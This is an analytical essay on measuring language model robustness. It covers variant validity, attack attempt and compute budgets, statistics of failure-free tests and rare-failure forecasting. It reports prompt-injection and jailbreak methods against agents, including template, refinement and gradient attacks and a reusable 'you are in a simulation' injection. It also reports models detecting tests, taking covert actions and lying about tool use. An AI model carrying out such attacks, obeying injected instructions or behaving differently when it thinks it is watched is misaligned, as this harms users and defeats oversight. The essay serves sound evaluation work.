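Even with fixed settings, a single score can hide very different behaviour. The same model gets a final worst-case score of 20.9 on an attacker's sound-alike spellings and 21.4 on typing errors. At a degree of 0.05 it does better on typing errors (35.5% against 23.4%), but at 0.6 it gets only 0.1% on them and still gets 16.4% on sound-alike spellings. Nearly all the sound-alike texts at 0.6 are valid, so the low weight on them wastes good evidence. For synonyms, the formula puts half the weight on a degree at which most of the failures are invalid, and changing the weights cannot correct the score at that degree.

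β has to do two jobs here: it discounts doubtful test cases, and it expresses how much the deployer worries about heavy damage. It would be clearer to keep these apart. The tester can publish the whole curve, with the share of valid failures at each degree beside it, and let deployers pick the degrees that matter to them. Chen and colleagues themselves suggest a step in this direction for future work, which is to use the human verdicts as the weights.

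### Variants written by language models

Language models now write many of the variants, usually in fluent prose, but a fluent variant can still be invalid. Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Verification*, had the model Vicuna rephrase medical questions and questions about whether the user was talking to a robot. Two annotators each checked 100 of the rephrasings and judged the label still correct for between 70% and 88%, depending on the annotator and the type of question. One original supposed that computers have emotions and then asked, "does that make you a computer or an actual human?" Vicuna changed "you" to "it", so the question was no longer about the chatbot. Both annotators rated the two versions as highly similar in meaning but agreed that the label had changed.

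Other rephrasings took the words too literally. "Where did my period go??" became "I seem to have misplaced my period." A similarity threshold does little to catch such cases, and its strictness depends on the embedding model. A threshold of 0.6 kept 67% of Vicuna's rephrasings of the robot questions with one embedding model and 82% with another.

Invalid variants also cause false alarms in metamorphic testing, which compares a model's answers before and after a change to the input and so needs no correct label. *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (2025) ran about 560,000 tests on GPT-4, Llama 3 and Hermes 2, using 36 kinds of change. Hermes 2 wrote the more complicated variants, such as paraphrases. On average, 18% of the tests failed. *From Untestable to Testable* (2026) reports that about 62% of 937 manually checked failures were real. If that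 sample is representative, the true failure rate is nearer 11%. *LLMORPH* (2026) reports that false alarms ranged from 0% to 70% depending on the change and the task, so a single correction would be wrong for most combinations of the two. Some of these false alarms came from how outputs were compared, and *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found that models used to judge whether outputs are harmful also make many errors.

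### Language models as checkers

A model can also check whether a variant keeps the original's meaning. The usual method is two-way entailment, which requires the original and the variant to each imply the other. Chen and Besenk (2026), in *Explanation-Guided Metamorphic Testing of Specialized Language Models*, used a small model to estimate the probability of entailment in each direction and rejected a variant if the lower probability was 0.08 or less. They also rejected variants with a large rise in perplexity. When they deleted important words from film reviews, 17.57% of the variants changed a small classifier's answer, but only 1.71% changed it and passed both checks.

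That comparison makes invalid variants look more common than they probably are, because the checks are strict in some ways and lax in others. When people judged 297 variants, the entailment check accepted 189, of which 179 (94.7%) had kept their label according to the human verdicts. But it rejected 66 of the 245 variants that people considered valid. The perplexity check accepted 66 of the 95 variants that people found unnatural. One of Chen and Besenk's examples changes "It provides a fresh perspective" to "It provides a fresh, albeit terrible, perspective". The variant's scores pass both checks, though many readers would no longer call it praise.

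A general-purpose language model can also judge entailment directly, but this takes more computation. *Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks* (Sharma, Formento and Lomuscio, 2026) rephrased users' questions to see whether a model would stop relying on the document it had been given. A language model judged whether the original and new questions implied each other. Some searches generated thousands of candidates, too many for this judge to check at every step, so they used a similarity threshold during the search and the judge checked only the final questions.

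Validity also depends on how difficult the text is. *Robust Answers, Fragile Logic* (2025) used a model to screen altered questions and then had people check 50 from each of three datasets. The meaning was preserved in 98% of simple arithmetic questions, 94% of longer mathematics problems and 88% of questions that need general knowledge and several steps of reasoning.

A checker can be much less accurate on the variants a model fails than on variants in general. Suppose that 1,000 of 10,000 variants are invalid because the right answer has changed. A checker with the error rates of Chen and Besenk's entailment check would accept about 190 of these and 6,570 of the 9,000 valid ones, so 97% of the variants it accepts would be valid. Suppose also that a good model gives an unexpected answer to 90% of the invalid variants and 5% of the valid ones. The test would then report about 171 false failures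 and 329 real ones, so about a third of the reported failures would be wrong.

A deliberate search can make this worse. In one of Sharma and colleagues' attacks, a language model keeps revising the question and receives a large penalty whenever the judge flags a change in meaning. The penalty steers the model away from most invalid questions, but also rewards any wording the judge wrongly accepts. People should therefore check a random sample of the search's final reported failures from each kind of change, even if the judge did well on ordinary variants.

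Annotators won't always agree on whether a variant's label is still correct. Casadio and colleagues' two annotators had an agreement of only 0.29, partly because the labels for the robot questions were ambiguous. If competent readers can't agree on the right answer, the tester should leave the variant out of the score and report how many were left out for this reason.

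## How many attempts and how much computing should the tester allow?

Even if every test case is valid, the score depends on how long the tester keeps trying. Suppose an attack on a bank's agent works once in 10,000 tries. A single try will almost certainly miss it, while unlimited tries will break any agent that can fail. Neither result helps the bank much. If the bank blocks each sender after 50 suspicious messages, one sender has about a 0.5% chance of getting through, but with a thousand senders there is a 99% chance that at least one will.

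The tester therefore has to take the number of attempts from the threat model, which should state how many people might attack, how often each can try before someone notices, and how much they can prepare.

### Repeating the same attack

In *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), formerly the US AI Safety Institute, measured how repeated attempts affect the success of agent hijacking. Agent hijacking is prompt injection through an email, file or web page that the agent reads. CAISI used AgentDojo, a set of simulated workplaces from ETH Zurich, to test an agent built on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was then among the most resistant models. In each scenario, the user asks for something legitimate, and the agent reads text in which an attacker tells it to do something else. The attack succeeds if the agent completes the attacker's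 task.

CAISI first worked with the UK's AI Security Institute to find better attacks. They developed attacks on a random sample of the user's tasks in a simulated office and tested them on tasks they had held back. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time and the strongest new one 81%. The new attacks also worked in the travel, messaging and banking simulations. All of this improvement came from work done before the test, so counting attempts would not measure it.

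CAISI then compared five tasks that an attacker might set:

- sending a harmless email to a stranger;
- downloading and running a malicious program;
- sending a stranger the user's two-factor login code;
- sending a personalised phishing email to everyone the user is meeting that day;
- emailing the user's five largest files to a stranger, deleting the originals and demanding a ransom.

The average success rate was 57% with one attempt and 80% with 25. CAISI repeated the same attacks, so the increase came from the randomness in the model's responses. If every attack had a 57% chance on each attempt, practically all of them would have succeeded within 25 attempts, so some must have been much less likely to succeed than others.

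The malicious program was one of the tasks that often succeeded, while file theft seldom did. CAISI recommends looking at each task separately because the consequences differ. An average gives the harmless email the same weight as the ransom demand. It would also make sense to run more attempts on the most damaging tasks, where even a rare success matters.

### A low rate per attempt, but no unbroken model

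Human attackers usually change their approach after a failure. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analysed a three-week public competition run by the security firm Gray Swan, in which 464 people tried to hijack agents built on 13 models. The agents used software tools, wrote code or operated a computer through its screen. An attack succeeded if it made the agent take a harmful action and, in most scenarios, kept the agent's final reply from revealing that action.

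Participants made 271,588 attempts, of which 8,648 (3.2%) succeeded. They broke every model, with success rates ranging from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They broke Gemini in all 37 scenarios that counted towards the results and Opus in 13. Opus faced about 12,000 attempts, so even a 0.5% success rate meant some 60 successes.

If people had spread those 12,000 attempts evenly, each scenario would have received about 324. If each attempt had a 0.5% chance of success, they would have broken Opus in about 30 scenarios. The successes probably clustered in the weaker scenarios. But participants also chose where to focus their effort, which may explain part of the gap between this estimate and the actual number.

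The number of successes against each model grew roughly in proportion to the number of attempts. The count includes repeated successes in the same scenario, so this doesn't mean that participants would eventually have succeeded in every scenario. But they showed no sign of running out of ideas. They made an average of 585 attempts each for a share of $40,000 in prizes, and a few skilled people had a disproportionate influence on the results. A criminal with more to gain might well keep trying for longer.

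Extra attempts may stop helping sooner when attacks are automated. AI4I (2026) tested leading models with jailbreaks and found that almost all the successes came from a language model that rewrote its prompt after each refusal, usually within the first one or two revisions. Fixed disguises such as ciphers succeeded at most 0.2% of the time, in roughly 50,000 attempts per model. If this pattern holds elsewhere, a tester with 100 attempts should make many fresh starts with a few revisions each, rather than use all 100 on one line of attack.

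Testers also have to decide what counts as an attempt. Dziemian and colleagues counted every exchange with an agent, but participants could see the agent's response before deciding whether to submit an attack for judging. Participants submitted 67,634 attacks. Dividing the same 8,648 successes by the number of submissions gives a success rate of 12.8%, four times the published rate.

Unlike most outsiders, the participants could see the conversation into which they were inserting text and knew the exact action they had to trigger. Dziemian and colleagues therefore describe the rates as an upper bound on how vulnerable the agents are to a single message. This seems right about the attackers' knowledge, but more skilled people, or the same people with more time, could have done better.

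### Counting operations instead of attempts

An attempt can be cheap or expensive. Pasting a request into a ready-made disguise takes almost no computing, while one step of a gradient-based search may involve running the model more than a hundred times. Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, propose to measure an attacker's effort in arithmetic operations. For a language model with *N* parameters that processes *L* tokens,

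operations ≈ 2*NL*.

A model with eight billion parameters needs about four trillion operations (4 TFLOPs) to process 250 tokens. Calculating gradients adds roughly twice that amount for each pass.

They compared three kinds of jailbreak, each with up to ten steps per harmful request:

- Templates put the request into one of eight ready-made disguises, such as a role-play or an encoding. Each step needs one answer from the target model.
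- Refinement uses another language model to rewrite the request after each refusal, so the operations of that model count too.
- Gradient search adds a string of tokens to the request and changes it step by step. Each step calculates gradients and tries out 128 candidate strings.

After every step, a language model judges whether the answer is harmful, and the attack stops if it is. The computing total includes the judge's operations.

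The results form a risk-compute curve. For each limit on the number of steps, the horizontal axis gives the average operations spent per request, and the vertical axis gives the share of requests for which the attack has succeeded. Two numbers summarise the curve. Compute to 50% risk is the average spent per request by the time half the requests have succeeded:

*C*₅₀ = the smallest *C*(λ) for which *R*(λ) ≥ 0.5,

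where *C*(λ) is the average number of operations and *R*(λ) the success rate with at most λ steps. If the attack never reaches 50%, the value is infinite.

Average efficiency is the risk the attacker gains per unit of computing. The printed formula divides the area under the curve by the total computing, which would give the curve's average height, a number between 0 and 1. The published values are in risk per TFLOP, so they must have been divided again by the amount of computing.

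The table shows results for four training stages of Tulu3, an open model with eight billion parameters, on 200 harmful requests from the HarmBench benchmark. Each cell gives the success rate after ten steps, followed by the compute to 50% risk in TFLOPs.

| Training stage | Templates | Refinement | Gradient search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 100%; 9.2 | 100%; 11.2 | 100%; 59.3 |
| Trained on example answers | 50%; 52.4 | 42%; never | 31%; never |
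| Then trained on preferences | 67%; 40.9 | 75%; 79.9 | 52%; 521.2 |
| Then trained with checkable rewards | 90%; 25.7 | 79%; 72.4 | 54%; 503.6 |

All three attacks succeed on every request against the base model, so they would look equally dangerous if the tester reported only success rates. But gradient search needs 6.4 times as much computing as templates to reach a 50% success rate. With 600 TFLOPs, an attacker could reach that rate on about 65 requests using templates, or on ten using gradient search.

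Training on example answers gave the best protection, and the two later stages weakened it. A developer who tested only the version produced by that training would have overestimated the finished model's protection. Average efficiency is useful for comparing attacks on that version because neither refinement nor gradient search reached 50% against it, but refinement gained seven times as much risk per operation.

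Ehghaghi and colleagues also compared sizes of the Qwen2.5 model. From the 0.5-billion-parameter version to the 7-billion-parameter version, the compute needed to reach 50% risk rose 20-fold for gradient search but only 2.8-fold for templates, which still succeeded on 94% of requests against the larger model. They conclude that size protects much better against attacks that need a lot of compute than against those that need little. Part of the 20-fold increase arises because each pass through the larger model takes about 14 times as many operations. But the larger model was also harder to break, as the success rate of gradient search fell from 99% to 73%.

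Developers gave one version of another small model, Qwen3-4B, extra safety training on attacks in ordinary language, with mixed results. Templates needed slightly more computing to reach 50% risk against it (24.5 TFLOPs compared with 21.2), but the success rate of gradient search rose from 36% to 67%. Protection also varied by subject, with the hardest category of harm needing about five times as much computing as the easiest.

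These results come from open models with at most eight billion parameters. The study used a single automated judge, which makes mistakes. "Never" means only that the attack didn't reach 50% within ten steps. The count of operations leaves out human effort, such as the days that CAISI's staff might spend inventing an attack. It also includes the judge's marking, which a person who reads the answers doesn't need.

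The absolute figures also look too low. The judge has eight billion parameters and reads about 2,000 tokens each time, which takes 32 TFLOPs by the study's formula. But the published total for templates to reach 50% risk against the smallest Qwen2.5 model is only 8.2 TFLOPs. Comparisons within the table are more reliable if the undercount is about the same throughout.

### Is it enough to make attacks expensive?

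Security engineers have long judged systems by the effort needed to break them, and Ehghaghi and colleagues want developers of language models to do the same. They consider a model secure enough if breaking it costs more than the attacker can expect to gain.

The costs in their experiments are too low to deter attackers. Gradient search, the most expensive of the three attacks, took at most ten hours on one graphics processor for 200 requests, or three minutes per request. If the processor rents for $1 an hour, each request costs at most five cents. A defence that made the attack twenty times more expensive would raise that to a dollar.

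Costs also fall over time. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the new models cost less than their predecessors, at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. Suppose an attacker rehearses on a private copy of an agent, using 20,000 input tokens and 2,000 output tokens each time. At these prices, 200 rehearsals cost $48, and the victim sees none of them.

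Attackers can reuse a successful attack, which is a more serious problem for the economic argument. In the competition, 63 nearly identical attacks told the agent that it was in a simulation. Together they worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios, including four from a preliminary round, and on nine models. When Dziemian and colleagues reran a selection of successful attacks, those that had succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 worked on the other models between 44% and 81% of the time. In Ehghaghi and colleagues' experiments, strings prepared on a model with half a billion parameters succeeded on 15% of requests to a model with eight billion.

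CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that attacks transferred mainly from robust models to less robust ones, and rarely in the other direction. A company that deploys a weak model therefore can't assume that attackers will need to run a new search, because they may already have an attack that worked on a more robust model.

Testers should thus compare the cost of finding an attack with the attacker's gain from all its victims. If a search costs $10,000 and the attacker sends the resulting email to 100,000 inboxes, the search costs ten cents per inbox. Raising the cost is a stronger defence if each attack has to fit one particular target, or if the developer can detect and block a new attack soon after its first use. Neither condition is likely to hold reliably for a widely used agent that reads everyone's email.

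### What developers report

Anthropic publishes attack success rates for several numbers of attempts. VentureBeat cites Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. When the model operated a computer through its screen, an attack succeeded 17.8% of the time on a single attempt and 78.6% by the 200th. With additional safeguards, the rate after 200 attempts was 57.1%. In a coding environment, none of the 200 attempts succeeded.

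Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 (September 2026) uses attacks that Gray Swan selected from its competitions. The table gives the percentage chance that an attacker has succeeded at least once.

| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4 | 3.6 | 4.8 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6 | 4.9 | 6.5 |

After 15 attempts, the figure was between 24% and 53% for most of the other developers' models in the comparison. The best of them, Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash, had 9.2%.

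These numbers depend on the attacks as well as the number of attempts. In July, The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reported a rate of 2.0% for Opus 5 after 15 attempts on the same benchmark. By September the rate was 4.8%, after Anthropic had added nine scenarios and 670 attacks to the results and Gray Swan had started testing with some of the product's safety filters switched on.

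An attacker's preparation can matter even more. Gray Swan also builds an automated attacker called Shade, which learns from earlier attempts against Claude models. Anthropic reports results for an earlier version and for one that trained longer on more varied attacks. Each version had 200 attempts at each of the same 40 coding scenarios. The Claude models reasoned before answering and had no filter against prompt injection.

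| Model | Earlier attacker: attempts | Earlier attacker: scenarios | Better-trained attacker: attempts | Better-trained attacker: scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 31 of 40 | 56.87% | 38 of 40 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9.70% | 31 of 40 | 86.87% | 40 of 40 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.68% | 27 of 40 | 90.93% | 40 of 40 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 7 of 40 | 19.47% | 36 of 40 |

Opus 5 went from second best to worst with the number of attempts unchanged. Reporting "200 attempts" without describing the attacker's training therefore leaves out much of the effort behind the result.

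The figures for Fable 5.1 describe the product more than the model, because in the second test a safety filter sent about 64% of its requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and every successful attack was on a response from that model. When Anthropic turned on its prompt injection filter, the share of attempts that succeeded against Fable 5.1 fell from 56.87% to 12.80%, but the attacker still succeeded at least once in 36 of the 40 scenarios. The filter would therefore help a great deal if an attacker had only one attempt, but very little if they had 200.

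Anthropic calls this a highly permissive test. Shade had trained on the same scenarios used to score it, whereas a real attacker usually doesn't know the details of the target and risks detection with each attempt. These differences are good reasons not to treat 38 out of 40 as a forecast, but they matter less for an attacker who can practice on a copy of the product.

OpenAI's published figures tend to be single rates. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* describes an update from August 2026, in which instructions hidden in an agent's material succeeded between 2.94% and 3.77% of the time, depending on the model version. OpenAI reports that the later GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests of jailbreaks for cyberattacks, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

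The success rate for single attempts doesn't show how many scenarios would have at least one success after repeated attempts. With 20 independent attempts per scenario, a rate of 3.77% could mean success in 54% of scenarios if each were equally vulnerable, or in only 3.77% if every attempt succeeded in those scenarios and none succeeded elsewhere.

In Google's *How we estimate the risk from prompt injection attacks on AI systems*, several automated attacks revise a malicious email in response to what the agent does. Most of the effort goes into preparation, because Google makes the attacks as strong as it can before measuring how often the finished emails succeed. To interpret such a success rate properly, readers also need to know how many revisions each attack went through.

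For a product that faces attackers, a tester could report the share of scenarios broken after 1, 10, 100 and perhaps 1,000 attempts, and state separately how much rehearsal and computing went into the attacks. A deployer could pick the number of attempts closest to its own situation. A bank that blocks suspicious senders quickly might start with ten attempts per sender, but it should multiply that by the number of senders it expects and assume that at least some of them have practised elsewhere.

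## What can a small test say about a large deployment?

A test set for a language model usually contains hundreds or thousands of queries, but the most popular models answer billions a day. A failure that happens once in a million queries will almost certainly not appear in such a test, but it will happen about 1,000 times in a billion queries. Testers therefore often have to judge a model by a test in which nothing went wrong.

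### What a test without failures shows

If a system fails in 1% of trials, the probability that 299 independent trials all succeed is 0.99^299, or just under 5%. A tester who sees no failures in 299 such trials can rule out a failure rate of 1% or more at the usual 95% confidence level. Ruling out a lower rate *p* takes about 3/*p* trials without a failure, so a rate ten times lower takes ten times as many trials.

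How far a clean result should change anyone's mind also depends on what they believed before and what they are comparing. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, compares a risky model, which fails at a rate *p*ᵤ, with an acceptable one, which fails at a lower rate *p*ₛ. The likelihood ratio of a clean test with *n* trials is

Λ = [(1 − *p*ᵤ) / (1 − *p*ₛ)]^*n*,

and multiplying the earlier odds that the model is risky by Λ gives the new odds. A ratio close to 1 means that the test has shown almost nothing.

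Kaur usually sets the acceptable rate at half the risky one. Suppose a tester starts with even odds that the model has the risky rate or the acceptable one, then runs 520 prompts without a failure. If the risky rate is 1% and the acceptable rate is 0.5%, Λ is 0.07, and the probability that the model has the risky rate falls from 50% to about 7%. If the rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, Λ is 0.77 and the probability falls only to about 44%. The table shows how many trials without a failure the tester needs to meet different standards of evidence.

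| Standard | Risky rate 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% | 0.001% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Odds of a risky model fall by half | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| Risky model has under a 5% chance of a clean test | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |
| Odds fall tenfold | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
| Odds fall a hundredfold | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

How far the odds that a model is risky should fall before release depends on how bad each mistake would be. If releasing a risky model would be 100 times as bad as needlessly delaying an acceptable one, and the odds start even, the tester should require a hundredfold fall. About half as many trials are enough for the same fall if the risky model is compared with one that never fails.

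Kaur takes 100,000 independent trials as the most that a benchmark can feasibly include. At that size, even a test with no failures can't halve the odds if the risky rate is below about 1.4 × 10⁻⁵, or one in 72,000. To cut the odds a hundredfold, the risky rate must be at least about one in 11,000. A tester with a bigger budget could run a million trials and lower both boundaries tenfold, but a failure rate of one in ten million queries would still be far below both.

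These calculations assume independent trials, which is a serious problem for robustness tests. RobTest's 100,000 variants per perturbation degree come from only 1,000 inputs, and variants of one input tend to succeed or fail together. A common correction divides the number of trials by

1 + (*m* − 1)ρ,

where *m* is the number of variants per input and ρ is the correlation between their outcomes. With 100 variants per input and a correlation of 0.1, the 100,000 variants count as only about 9,200 independent trials. Kaur calls this correction a first approximation, but the direction is certain, because correlated trials always make a clean result less informative.

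Testers also need to state what they counted. Kaur's example is Anthropic's report that Claude 2, an early model, gave a harmful response to four of 328 prompts. Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, so readers can't work out what share of responses was harmful, which is the figure that matters to users.

### When a clean result means nothing

The same formula applies to a deliberate search. Let *q*₁ be the chance that the search finds a failure in a risky model and *q*₀ the chance that it finds one in an acceptable model. If these are 90% and 10%, one unsuccessful search cuts the odds that the model is risky by a factor of nine. A fixed benchmark would need about 4,400 prompts without a failure to cut the odds as much if risky models fail on 0.1% of prompts and acceptable models on 0.05%. A skilled tester who tries a hundred prompts, adapting each to the last response, has run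 only one trial. A second trial requires starting again with a different person or random seed.

If the search succeeds 90% of the time against risky and acceptable models alike, Λ is 1, and a failed search gives no information about whether a model is risky or acceptable. Invalid test cases can cause this, because even an acceptable model fails them. A high attack success rate alone therefore doesn't prove that a test is useful.

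The tester can estimate *q*₁ by running the search on a model known to have the weakness. Kaur finds that developers often build such models but almost never publish the result. Estimating *q*₀ is harder because it requires a model that the tester already knows to be acceptable.

### Forecasting failures that the test didn't find

A clean test yields more information if the tester records how close each query came to failing. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, start from the elicitation probability, the chance that one sampled answer to a given query shows the unwanted behaviour. A model may refuse a harmful request almost every time and still comply once in 10,000 samples. The method extrapolates from the queries with the highest elicitation probabilities:

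1. Estimate the elicitation probability *p* of each test query.
2. Convert it into a score, ψ = −log(−log *p*), which rises as *p* rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores, and for each one calculate the share *S* of queries that score higher.
4. Fit a straight line, log *S* = *a*ψ + *b*, to those ten points.
5. Extend the line to the score that only one query in *n* should exceed, ψ = −(log *n* + *b*)/*a*, and convert that score back into a probability.

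The double logarithm produces a simple pattern. Suppose the line implies that one query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10⁻⁶, and one in 1,000 has at least 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4, and shrinks by another third with every further tenfold increase in queries. The forecast is then about 0.2% for the worst query in 10,000 and 1.7% for the worst in 100,000. The statistical theory of extreme values gives some reason to expect a straight line, because the largest values from many different distributions behave this way, but it doesn't guarantee one.

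Jones and colleagues forecast three quantities for a deployment with *n* queries:

- Worst-query risk is the highest elicitation probability among the *n* queries.
- Behaviour frequency is the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds a threshold, such as 50%.
- Aggregate risk is the chance of at least one failure if the model answers each query once, or 1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…(1 − *p*ₙ).

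Worst-query risk, the share of queries above a threshold, and aggregate risk can differ greatly. If each of 10,000 queries has an elicitation probability of 0.01%, the worst-query risk is 0.01% and no query passes a 50% threshold, but the aggregate risk is 63%.

To test the forecasts, they had a language model write up to 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. They fitted the line on 100 to 1,000 queries and forecast the results for 10,000 to 90,000 others, mainly for two Claude models and their versions before safety training. The baseline fitted a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten, which assumes that −log *p* has a log-normal distribution. The table gives the average error in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means the forecast was off by a factor of ten.

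| Quantity | Line through the top ten | Log-normal baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Behaviour frequency | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Aggregate risk | 1.3 | 2.5 |

The line underestimated the worst-query risk in 34% of cases, while the baseline underestimated it in 72%, so the line's errors were more often cautious overestimates. Of the misuse forecasts that extrapolated from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% fell within a factor of ten of the true risk.

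An average error of 1.7 still means being wrong by a factor of about 50. Across the worst-query experiments, 72% of forecasts were within a factor of ten. If that share and the average cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been wrong by a factor of more than 1,000 on average. The size of the test also mattered. With 100 test queries and 10,000 deployment queries, the line's error was 2.15, no better than the baseline's 2.10, but with 1,000 test queries it fell to 1.29.

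In most of these experiments, Jones and colleagues measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, because the model can calculate this in a single pass. A real answer can give the same information in many different words. In a smaller experiment, they sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a key term. The forecasts had an average error of only 0.17, and 75% of them correctly predicted whether the worst query's chance of failure would exceed 50%.

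### Cheaper estimates for each query

Sampling thousands of answers to every query takes a lot of compute. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, use importance sampling to need fewer samples. They alter the model's internal activity to make harmful answers more likely, sample from the altered model, and correct for the change. If the altered model is 100 times as likely as the original to give a particular harmful answer, that answer counts as one hundredth of a failure. The estimates matched those from ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, but the method requires full access to the model.

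Their results show that testing one answer per question can miss most of the questions that a model will sometimes answer harmfully. Llama-3.1-8B's most likely answer was harmful for 1.6% of 313 harmful questions. When they sampled 10,000 answers to each question, the model responded harmfully at least once to 74.0% of them.

Harmless-looking changes in wording also had large effects. A language model reworded each question 25 times without trying to defeat the safeguards. For one question about spreading xenophobia, the estimated chance of a harmful answer from Phi-4, a small open model, rose from about one in a million to 19% under the rewording most likely to produce one. A tester who estimates the risk from one wording per question could be wrong by several orders of magnitude.

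Angell and colleagues also used 30% of the rewordings to accurately forecast the worst-query risk among the other 70%. But they split the rewordings at random, so nearly every original question probably had versions in both groups. The experiment therefore supports forecasts about new wordings of familiar questions more strongly than forecasts about new questions.

### Are the test queries like the real ones?

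Kaur's sample sizes and Jones and colleagues' forecasts apply to deployment only if the test queries come from the same distribution as the real ones. If a million dictated messages produce no failures, typed messages may still produce some. Kaur used a measure of textual similarity to compare two well-known sets of harmful prompts with 9,089 queries from real chats. The harmful prompts had an average similarity of about 0.18 to one another and about 0.06 to the real queries. But the real chats were mostly ordinary use, so the comparison doesn't show whether the harmful prompts resemble real attacks.

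A sample from the right distribution can also miss the kind of query that matters. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) gives this as one of two reasons the fitted line can be wrong. The other is that the true tail isn't straight. Suppose one query in 50,000 asks an agent to close a dead relative's account, and the agent handles these requests very badly. A test of 1,000 queries has a 2% chance of including one, while a deployment with a million queries will include about 20. If the test includes none, its ten highest scores all come from other kinds of query, and the line forecasts a risk that is much too low.

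Some methods avoid the question by choosing an artificial distribution of prompts. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) generate prompts from random numbers, then search in stages for increasingly extreme responses, such as very long ones. If there are three stages and a tenth of the prompts that reach each stage pass it, the estimated probability is one in 1,000. They describe the results as reference measures for comparing models and say explicitly that these are not estimates of how often users will see the behaviour.

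Even a representative sample goes out of date. Attackers change their prompts once they see what works, users bring new tasks to more capable models, and developers add tools and rewrite the standing instructions. Jones and colleagues tested only changes in the number of queries, not in their content. They hope that past queries will represent future ones for many risks. That is more plausible for typing errors than for attacks.

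### Does the model notice that it is being tested?

The model may also behave differently in a test than in real use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 models to tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. Each model's score is the chance that it gives a random test transcript a higher "test" rating than a random real one, so guessing would score 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of three leading developers did better than its predecessors. The study asked the models directly and did not measure whether they think about testing unprompted or act on it.

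Models can recognise a test without mentioning it. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites results from the UK's AI Security Institute on two versions of Anthropic's Claude. When asked afterwards, Opus 4.5 identified 12.5% of tests and Opus 4.6 identified 45.5%, yet the share of tests in which the model said unprompted that it might be in a test fell from 11.0% to 2.3%. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), a simple classifier could use a model's internal activity to separate test prompts from deployment prompts, and this worked for all six models studied. A tester who only searches the model's written reasoning for words such as "test" will therefore miss many cases.

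OpenAI reports that models' awareness of being evaluated has already influenced the results of alignment tests, which check whether a model deceives its users or pursues goals of its own. In experiments, inserting or removing this awareness changed how often models took covert actions, though the size and direction of the effect varied between models. A model may behave better because it thinks someone is watching, or worse because it thinks its actions have no consequences. Attackers already exploit the second possibility by telling an agent that it is in a simulation.

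Whether a model suspects a test probably matters less for typing errors than for attacks on agents, since suspicion gives it little reason to read a misspelled word differently. But if an agent refuses every suspicious transfer because it recognises that a bank is simulated, 10,000 trials without a failure all depend on that recognition. They are much weaker evidence about how the agent would behave with a real bank than 10,000 independent trials would be.

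### Replaying real conversations

One way to make a test reflect real use is to build it from real conversations. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI describe such a method in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They take a random sample of recent ChatGPT conversations, remove identifying details, cut each conversation off after a user's message, and have the unreleased model write the next response. Another model grades the responses for 20 kinds of misconduct, and the share of bad responses becomes the forecast. After the release, they grade real conversations in the same way to check the forecast.

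The conversations contain users' misspellings, rewordings and digressions at their natural rates, so the tester doesn't have to estimate how common each one is. OpenAI's graders looked for misconduct, but a deployer could use the same replays to check for wrong answers.

The replays were also hard to recognise as tests. When asked whether transcripts were tests, GPT-5.2 classified 98.9% to 100% of those in each group of conventional tests that way, compared with 5.38% of real conversations and 5.12% of replayed ones. It often relied on obvious signs, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called "solution.py".

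The table shows some of the forecasts for GPT-5.4, in cases per 100,000 responses. The last column gives the rate for its predecessor, GPT-5.2, which is what a tester would forecast by assuming no change.

| Misconduct | Forecast | Actual | Predecessor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about the use of tools | 198.2 | 206.8 | 65.0 |
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 15.9 | 15.9 | 25.0 |
| Fabricating facts | 127.2 | 322.3 | 267.7 |
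| "Calculator hacking" | 1.7 | 35.2 | 11.0 |

In calculator hacking, the model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while behaving as if it had run a search. The forecast for this behavior was too low by a factor of 21. Over all 20 categories, the replays were not significantly more accurate than assuming that rates would not change. They were more accurate in 11 of the 20. Among the 11 categories where the rate had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, they were more accurate in eight.

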